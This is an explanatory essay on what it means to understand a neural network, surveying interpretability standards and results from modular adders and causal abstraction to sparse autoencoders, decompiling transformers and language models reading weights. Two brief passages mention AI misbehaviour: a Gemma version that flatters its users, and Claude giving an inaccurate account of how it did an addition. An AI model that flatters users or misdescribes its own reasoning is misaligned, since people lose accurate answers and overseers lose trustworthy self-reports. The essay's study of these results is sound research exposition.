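Nanda and colleagues could say they understood their modular adder because they had a formula for its answers, had found the parts of the formula in its weights, and could predict what would happen when they removed those parts. For larger networks, researchers often achieve only one of these, so it matters which one counts as understanding. Researchers and philosophers have proposed at least six standards.

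### Knowing the recipe

The least demanding standard is knowing the training rule, the network's design and the data. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the best case for it in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They note that a few screens of code can train a network to play Go or recognise objects, and that their students come to understand that code.

They think the recipe may be the most that people can grasp, because the finished network can't be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, they put the number of reasonably likely games at 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a rule that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Go players have many useful rules, but any short list omits much of what a strong player needs. A system with a wide range of abilities should be even harder to compress, because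 it also has to store particulars such as what balloons are made of.

Someone who knows the recipe can also change the design and train a different network, while a file of weights is of little use beyond the task it already does.

Philosophers have terms for what someone who knows only the recipe lacks. Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every step that matters to its result, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes knowing a program's algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. Anyone can have the last two kinds of knowledge about an open language model, but not knowledge of its algorithm.

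In one puzzle, contestants received a transformer trained on labels generated by a secret rule, and had to find both the rule and the network's mechanism. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes how the network assigns its labels, but argues that it never learned the rule. Someone who knew the rule and assumed that the network followed it would therefore have been wrong about the network's algorithm.

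### Predicting behaviour

By another standard, a person understands a network if they can predict its output for inputs they haven't tried. This is easy to test, and it is what people who rely on a network need most. The philosopher Carl Hempel also tied understanding to prediction, arguing that a good explanation shows that an event was to be expected.

However, someone could predict the network's outputs perfectly by running a copy of it, without understanding how it works. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) discusses a similar example from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, an oracle that is always right but gives no idea how it makes its predictions. De Regt proposes asking whether scientists can recognise a theory's typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who knows the pizza method of modular addition passes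 this test, because they can tell without calculating that a network with a single circle will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of it. Someone who only had a copy of the network would have to run it to find out.

Chirimuuta argues that prediction and understanding can conflict. For nearly three decades, researchers controlled robotic arms from recordings of the motor cortex using a formula in which each neuron has a preferred direction of movement. The neuron's response falls off with the cosine of the angle from that direction, so at 60 degrees it is half as strong. The formula also assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, which is false, but it is easy to picture and worked surprisingly well. Machine-learning methods predict neural activity far more accurately but give neuroscientists less understanding of it.

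Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that a network that recognises skin cancer can help doctors understand the disease if independent research supports the link between how a mole looks and whether it is dangerous. Sullivan thinks a lack of evidence for that link limits understanding more than the network's opacity or complexity does. This seems right about understanding skin cancer, but it doesn't address how the network itself works, which is the question here.

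### Describing it at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982) that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The top level states what the system computes and why, the middle level gives the algorithm and the form in which it stores information, and the bottom level describes the physical parts. A cash register, for example, computes sums because the order in which a customer presents the goods shouldn't affect the bill. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and its parts might be gears or transistors.

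Marr argued that the parts alone explain little, just as nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. Nanda and colleagues explain the modular adder at all three of Marr's levels: what it computes (remainders), the method it uses (trigonometry) and the parts that carry out the method (433 units).

To see whether the usual experiments could lead to such an account, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried them on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early home computers, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage, and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors does a small, general job, and only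 one game happened to rely on it enough to stop when it was removed, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations and patterns in the transistors' activity and found many, but none that amounted to the engineers' description of the chip, with its registers and its adder.

The study criticizes the methods, but its standard for judging them was easy to set, because everyone can see that the experiments should have produced the engineers' description of the chip. A trained network may have no such description. Engineers designed the chip in separate parts, but nothing in gradient descent requires a network to have them. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature because its atoms are interchangeable, but Lillicrap and Kording point out that each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. A network's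 weights are similar in that respect.

Even the top level is hard to specify for a language model. "It computes the probability of the next token" describes the form of the output but not which probabilities are right, whereas "it adds" determines the correct answer to every sum on a cash register.

### Rebuilding it from the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording would be satisfied by an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks if people could use it to write a powerful Go or vision network directly, without training. A vague explanation cannot pass this test. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network suggests that something like this language exists for simple games, and Mehta and colleagues' 200-word rebuilding test applies the same idea to written networks.

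However, a rebuilt network can do the same job in a different way. One example comes from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies mathematical explanations of neural networks. A related network with 432 weights reads ten numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy.

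ARC's researchers could read some of its 16 units. Two of them, call them A and B, work together to keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number *x* arrives, their values change to approximately

new A = ReLU(A + B)

new B = ReLU(x − A − B)

Both start at zero. For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, they go through these values:

| Input | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
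| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A holds the previous maximum and B holds any increase, so their sum is the current maximum. Three more units compute similar maxima, two of which leave out one of the earlier numbers. Leaving out a number is useful because, if that lowers the maximum, the largest number must be in the position left out.

The researchers extended this idea into a hand-written network with 22 units. It computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn and is right 99% of the time, which makes it better than the trained network. But they could not interpret the dense connections of most of the trained network's other 11 units, and they found no counterpart in their design for most of its units. To explain the trained network, a hand-written one would also have to make the same mistakes and have matching parts.

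### Interventions and causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for the parts of a network to match the parts of a simple algorithm. It requires a map that links the network's internal activity to the algorithm's intermediate results. Changing an intermediate result must then affect the algorithm's answer in the same way that making the corresponding change to the linked activity affects the network's answer.

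One hypothesis about a network that adds three numbers is that it adds the first two and then the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, and copies the activity that supposedly holds 4 + 5 from the second run into the first, where it replaces the activity for 1 + 2. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis's score is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

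Swapping activity has an advantage over looking for correlations, because a network may contain information that it never uses. A swap changes the answer only if later layers use the swapped activity.

However, a match is informative only if the map's complexity is limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. The proof needs some fairly mild conditions, roughly that different inputs produce different internal states and that changing those states can produce any answer. We learn nothing about the network from such a match, because a complicated enough map can work out the input from the internal state, run the algorithm itself, and choose a new state that gives the desired answer.

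An experiment also showed this in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is "Anna". Untrained language models with random weights could not do this task, but with a powerful enough map, they matched an algorithm for it on 100% of swaps.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which build each new quantity as a weighted sum of the old ones. This assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, which suggests that a good score with a simple map is still some evidence about the network.

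### When several explanations fit

Even without exotic maps, more than one explanation can meet the standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A programmer could write XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two versions compute different intermediate results.

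Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both matched it perfectly under interventions. Each matched in several different places in the network. They then started from the network instead of from an algorithm, and looked for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found many, and each could be consistently interpreted as several different circuits of logic gates.

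XOR on true-or-false inputs has only four cases, which leaves little evidence to rule out an explanation. A task with more cases would presumably leave fewer candidates. Still, the result shows that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues mention that one could accept this and ask only that an explanation help people predict or change the network. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs stricter tests.

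Researchers came across the same difficulty by accident in networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement, and five objects have 120 of them. Applying one and then another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two permutations and must output the permutation that results.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, and mathematicians can assign one to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out the two permutations in turn. On this account, the network looks up both matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation that matches the product. The clock method for modular addition is a special case, in which each matrix rotates a circle. Two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of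 the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with those two patterns reduced the loss on unseen examples by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and concluded that the network does something else. In their account, a typical unit checks one fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. This happens when the place to which the first permutation moves object 1 is the same place whose contents the second permutation moves to place 5. The unit gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation, and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so the two values add up to zero exactly when the places match. If object 1 goes to place 2 and the second permutation moves the contents of place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second permutation moves the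 contents of place 4 to place 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and object 1 does not end up in place 5. Twenty-five such facts, one for each combination of object and place, identify any permutation.

The set of all permutations that put object 1 in place 5 is an example of a coset. Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the units in their networks responded to cosets. Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their coset account equally well, and apart from one trivial case they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. They also predicted that a unit should work better if it kept negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, since it only has to distinguish zero from everything else. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the loss fell.

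Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, think both teams saw part of the structure. Suppose there are four objects, placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical faces. Each permutation of the objects then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which can be written as a matrix. A unit tied to one corner uses entries of this matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found, but it also responds to cosets, because it gives the same value to all permutations that do the same thing to its corner. With five objects, the corners become five points in four dimensions, and a complete set has 25 units, one for each pair of points.

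Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and got results in the same direction. In this case, at least, interventions could refute an explanation much more convincingly than confirm one.

Even if the method were settled, part of the algorithm would remain open, because networks trained from different seeds use different families of matrices. Wu and colleagues can explain why networks more often learn a family that needs 25 units than one of the same dimension that needs 100, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting which family a network will learn as an open problem.

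### Short proofs

To show that their account was better than earlier ones, Wu and colleagues used a method from Jason Gross and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but takes a long time and requires no understanding. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no time, but is worthless. An explanation of the network is good if it leads to a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

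This standard is hard to cheat on. The proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then puts an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the explanation is wrong, the difference is large and the guarantee is weak but still true.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Using their explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset account never let them prove an accuracy above 0%, and neither did their own explanation for about half the networks. When they examined those networks, they found that many did differ from the explanation. The earlier tests had missed these differences, since all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported.

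A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the explanation may be sound and the proof merely clumsy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* raises the deeper objection that a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every accidental interaction between parts of the network. In a large network, those allowances add up until the proof establishes very little. Proving that something has no structure is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random gives that estimate immediately.

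ARC would let researchers explain a network by assuming that parts of it are unrelated until someone points out a connection. This gives an estimate that may need revising, not a guarantee.

### Surprise accounting

To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC counts bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which can be combined in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so together they carry 256 bits of surprise.

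The last gate in the circuit is an OR gate. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so each "true" now carries only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of information, or 106.25 bits for all 256.

The two halves of the circuit that feed the last gate are also opposites. For instance, if one half computes "A and B", the other computes "not A or not B", so one of them is always true. To confirm this, a reader has to check 15 pairs of places where a NOT gate might be and 7 pairs of AND and OR gates, which takes 22 bits.

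| What the reader has noticed | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row is barely an improvement, because the reader uses 15 bits to save slightly more than 15. The last pattern takes 7 bits and saves 91.

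A reader can stop at 23 bits because the circuit's author chose one half at random and made the other its opposite, so there was nothing else to find. ARC similarly defines full understanding of a trained network as an explanation whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Under this definition, a long lookup table can be a perfectly good explanation of a network that has memorised random facts.

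A weakness of the method is that the total depends on which alternatives are counted. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities, and allowing more kinds of gate would change the total. For a real network, it is far from obvious which alternatives to count. It is also unclear how to measure the selection that training applied, though the size of the weights file is an upper limit.

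### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

The networks in *AlgZoo* show how demanding the definition is. The smallest one that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and finds the smaller of two numbers, with a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

Since the network uses only multiplication, addition and ReLU, its inputs fall into a few regions, and within each region the output follows a simple formula. The researchers needed 14 bits to record the signs of the weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1. Another 4 bits recorded which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions. In two further regions, the coefficients had to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which took 11 bits each to record. The total is 40 bits, and the error rate calculated from these facts almost exactly matches the measured one. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about 40 bits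 of selection, so it counts this network as fully understood.

The next network has 32 weights and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even at this size, it has too many regions to check one by one without exploiting approximate symmetries. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure.

The approach failed for a model with 432 weights. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input sequence, and the units that the researchers could interpret didn't account for the model's 95.3% accuracy. As of January 2026, they could not calculate the accuracy from the weights as well as they could estimate it by testing random inputs, and they said that doing so would be a major breakthrough. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 900 million times as many weights.

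By most people's standards, the researchers understand something about the larger network, because they know how it keeps track of maxima. Under ARC's definition, this knowledge counts for little unless it leads to a good estimate of the network's accuracy. The definition is therefore better for showing that an explanation is complete than for measuring progress towards one. People could learn a great deal about how a language model works and still fall far short of meeting the definition.

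ARC does not expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation of a large network may be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself, and an algorithm would use it to answer questions about the network's behaviour. ARC has since estimated the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that these estimates are more accurate than averaging the outputs for many random inputs. This is only an early step, because random weights contain no learned algorithm. The technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that similar reasoning could estimate, without playing any games, how often one chess network would beat another.

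### Understanding a model and writing one

A hand-written equivalent would meet some of these standards almost automatically. Its programmers would know how they made it and could rebuild it from their design. They could probably also describe each part at Marr's three levels, because programmers usually decide what a part should do before they write it. Interventions would be easy to interpret too. If the program stores the subject of a sentence in a variable, anyone can change the variable and see what happens, without a complicated map.

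The programmers might still be unable to predict what their program would do without working through its steps, as with Turing's short program for the Manchester computer. Proving how well it performs would be harder still, because a proof requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for adding numbers but not for writing an essay. A program of a billion lines would also be opaque in Humphreys's sense, even if somebody understood each line.

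Understanding this program would not mean understanding a trained language model with the same abilities, just as ARC's 22-unit network did not explain the network with 432 weights.

People can also understand a model without being able to write one, except under the rebuilding standard, where understanding a model means being able to write it. They might learn exactly how a model stores facts and finds the right one but still not know the facts, much as someone can understand how a dictionary works without being able to write one from memory.

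They could then copy the facts out of the model. The result might be a readable program with the model's abilities, but its content would have come from training. It would therefore fail the authorship condition wherever the authors could give no reason of their own for an entry.

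## How much of a trained language model can be turned into readable rules

A trained language model contains some method for answering questions and fixing code, so people could try to translate that method into rules instead of inventing their own. Nanda and colleagues came close to doing this for a network that adds numbers modulo 113. A language model is much harder to translate because its individual units rarely have a clear meaning.

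### From units to features

In 2023, Anthropic researchers described a unit in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such mixtures are common. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent many more features of a text than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping patterns of activity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two units have to store three features:

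French: (1, 0)

citation: (−0.5, 0.87)

computer code: (−0.5, −0.87)

All three features change the first unit, so its activity alone reveals little. To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies both units' activities by the matching entries of the feature's pattern and adds the products. On a French text, the activities are (1, 0), so French scores 1 and the other two features score −0.5. ReLU turns the negative scores into zero. On a text with both citations and code, the activities are (−1, 0), and each of those two features scores 0.5 instead of 1. This works well when few features are present at once.

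A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for such patterns. It has the same form as a feed-forward layer:

features = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)

reconstruction = features × W₂ + b₂

Here x is the model's activity at one point. Gradient descent adjusts the tables so that the reconstruction is close to x while nearly all the features are zero on any given text. In the example, a perfect autoencoder would have the three patterns in its tables. It would reconstruct (1, 0) exactly but turn (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0), so it would lose some information even though its features are right.

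An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder imitates the step from one state to the next. The transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, again with few active features. Researchers can therefore replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders and run the result, called a replacement model. In Anthropic's best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

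Transcoders usually leave the attention layers as they are. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a personal project, replaced the attention layers of GPT-2 too, using separate transcoders for the queries and keys, for the values, and for the feed-forward layers. Each token typically has 10 to 20 active query or key features.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that good features do not guarantee readable connections. In the example above, anything that writes "French" into the two units also changes the reading for "code" by −0.5, although no rule links French to code. A large model has a huge number of these accidental connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues study the problem in a one-layer transformer, scoring each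 connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change improves the predictions.

### How much ability survives

In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity at one point in GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This score measures the ability lost by translating a single point in the network, and it can be calculated without anyone understanding the features.

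Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of a varied set of prompts. A different token isn't always worse, but a model that often diverges from the original after a word or two is a poor copy.

To study a single prompt, the researchers added the transcoders' errors back in and fixed the attention shares at their original values. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original model's, so the match isn't evidence that the features are correct. They said that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding how the model handled even a short prompt took a few hours.

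In November 2025, OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. One of these networks learned to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention layer then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. The researchers tested such explanations by switching off every part of the network not included in the explanation and checking that it could still do the task. The set of parts needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary transformer of similar ability. However, the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the largest were tiny by current standards.

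Gradient descent chose the values of both the features and the sparse weights, so neither are hand-written rules. A person or a language model labels a feature, for example "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it, but the replacement model runs on the vectors and doesn't use the label. A stricter test is to use the label without the vector. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the units in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers, then predict from each label alone how active the unit would be on new text. About 1,000 of the 307,200 units had labels that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect.

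The translation into features can also be longer than the original. Each feature needs one vector for reading and one for writing. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's vectors, but if it were 10,000, describing one point in the network with 16 million features would take 320 billion numbers.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Adding two-digit numbers is one of the few abilities for which several teams have looked for the algorithm inside ordinary language models, and their accounts sound quite different.

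Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found trigonometry in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models store a number as a position along a line and as angles on several circles, much like the modular adder. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add, the model in effect adds the angles, which the table gives as fractions of a full turn:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
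|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | close to 95 |

As in the modular adder, the extra circles help separate the right answer from its neighbours, which are only 3.6 degrees away on the last circle.

Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found parallel pathways. One estimates that the answer is around 92. Another has features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Together, these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own description is not a reliable source of its rules.

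Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) describe a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic in models that again include GPT-J. In their account, many units each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers from 80 to 99, another raises those from 90 to 110, and a third raises those ending in 5. Then all three units raise the score of 95, and only two raise the score of 85 or 105, although no unit computes the sum.

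These accounts partly overlap. A unit that favours answers ending in 5 responds once every ten numbers, so it can also be described as a wave on the circle that repeats every 10. Anthropic's two pathways correspond roughly to the long circle and the short ones. The accounts differ mainly in how compact the description can be. A few periods and one formula explain addition if the waves capture what the units do, but if each unit has its own irregular pattern, an accurate description has to list hundreds of patterns.

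None of the accounts is complete enough to run in place of the model's own arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles. Programmers don't need these rules anyway, since a computer can add with one instruction. Recovering rules would be much more useful for abilities that nobody can program, but those have no known answer to check the findings against.

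### Recovering whole programs

Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting from small transformers they had trained in the usual way.

Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path by which a token or a position can influence a layer. The rewriting is exact if the steps that rescale the vectors between layers can be replaced by fixed multiplications. The program does not yet explain the network, because the number of paths grows very quickly as layers are added. For two networks that find the most frequent letter in a text, the program had 56 lines for the one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines for the four-layer network.

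The method then deletes every line whose removal hardly changes the output and replaces tables of numbers with standard operations where this preserves the behaviour. Both programs shrank to the same three steps: average the letters to get the share of each, use the shares as scores, and output the letter with the highest score.

Another network had learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program has four lines. It averages the string so far, including a start marker, and compares the shares. After "((" and ")", the start marker has a share of 1/4, opening brackets 2/4 and closing brackets 1/4. The rules are:

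- another "(" is allowed if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than 4 times the share of the start marker (here 1/4 is less than 1, so yes)
- ")" is allowed if "(" has the larger share (yes)
- the string may end if the two shares are equal (no)

The start marker occurs exactly once, so the program can use its share to convert averages back into counts. Gradient descent found the same counting rule that a programmer would write.

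Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it made the same prediction as the network at every position. That is much stricter than matching half of all single tokens. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and also tested them on inputs of 51 to 150:

| Type of task | Networks that coped with longer inputs | Programs recovered | Networks that did not cope | Programs recovered |
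|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The networks that had learned a general method were mostly readable, and the rest were unreadable. Huang and colleagues think the unreadable ones rely on many special cases that no short program can capture. That is plausible, but failure to recover a program is weak evidence that none exists. For example, recovery worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep. It failed for a depth of 3 because the rescaling in that network could not be replaced by a fixed multiplication, although the network presumably counts brackets like the others.

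Some of the recovered programs also need interpretation. The sorting program contains an operation that matches no operation in the standard library, and the researchers worked out from sample inputs that it picks the largest entry. The random seed and the network's design affected whether a network worked on longer inputs, and therefore whether the researchers could decompile it.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be reducible to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but that it might contain small programs for particular jobs. In one known example, many language models continue a repeated passage by using a pair of attention calculations to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The decompiler recovered the same mechanism from a network trained to copy strings.

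### Language models that read weights

If translating a network takes too much human labour, AI systems might do it. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, which had no tools, the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly identified Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It also recognised whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles.

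Goedecke objects that the game networks are easy to read. Each input corresponds to one square of the board, and the prompt labels the inputs with roles such as "agent". Three lines of Python can show which squares matter most to the first layer. In Breakout, these squares form a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Doing such a calculation without running code is impressive, but it doesn't require understanding how the network chooses its moves. The ability is not limited to the strongest models. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model got three of the four games right, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

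Maier notes that the last layer of the image generators connects directly to the pixels, so its weights are almost pictures of the shape. Astra drew the shapes as outlines, although the generators fill them in.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, using new networks, more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. The Atari networks read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which isn't laid out like the screen. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts and identified three of the four games. It also recognized all 10 untrained networks as untrained.

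Claude did much worse when asked what a network had been trained on. The middle layers of three small language models had learned from Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English, but Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, though it correctly included the attention calculation that copies repeated text. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognises or can construct, and otherwise assumes what is usual. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* similarly describes weight reading as "local arithmetic plus priors". *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) reports that the reading in that experiment failed when the labels of a familiar dataset were in a different order.

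Astra named the training language of Takehi and colleagues' three models in all six attempts, but stated a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. Astra could not tell from the weights which of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M flattered its users. Once it could see the attention shares on texts it chose, it succeeded for all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight. Claude was given the model's vocabulary along with the weights, and picked the right version in all six of Kundu's attempts.

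### Repairing a looping language model

The result that attracted the most attention was Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before answering and tends to repeat itself endlessly. Before the repair, the model scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, without training, the score rose to 48.1% and the share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%.

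Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of sound reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight through Qwen, averaged the vectors for the looping texts and for the sound ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this is the loop direction *u*. The last table in a feed-forward layer is a list of vectors that the layer adds to the text's representation in varying amounts. Astra changed some of these vectors by the formula

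new w = w − α × (u · w) × u

where u · w is how far the vector w points along the loop direction. If *u* is (1, 0) and w is (0.2, 0.7), then α = 1 gives (0, 0.7), which no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6 the result is (−1, 0.7), which pushes it away. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to two of the layers | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
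| All vectors, α = 1 | 33% |
| All vectors, α = 2 | 43% |
| All vectors, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of *u* | 12.5% |
| 64 vectors in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The poor result with a random direction shows that the loop direction matters. But the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Similar edits to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which the unedited Qwen scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting. Maier notes that each budget of test passes was run only once, and that the run with 25 passes reached just 14.1%.

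Honnibal's complaint that the post mixes several techniques also applies here. Astra worked from the numbers alone only on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every real language model it wrote Python, and for Qwen it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. Goedecke points out that finding a direction and suppressing it is an established technique called steering. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is mathematically a special case of steering, but they also found that Astra's short invented texts worked much better than Qwen's own output for identifying the direction.

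Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity under set conditions. Here, the edit had to push looping text away from *u* and leave sound reasoning almost unchanged. The linear program took minutes instead of eight hours, changed an eighth as many weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. Finding *u* with a simple repetition detector and no language model still gave 47.8%.

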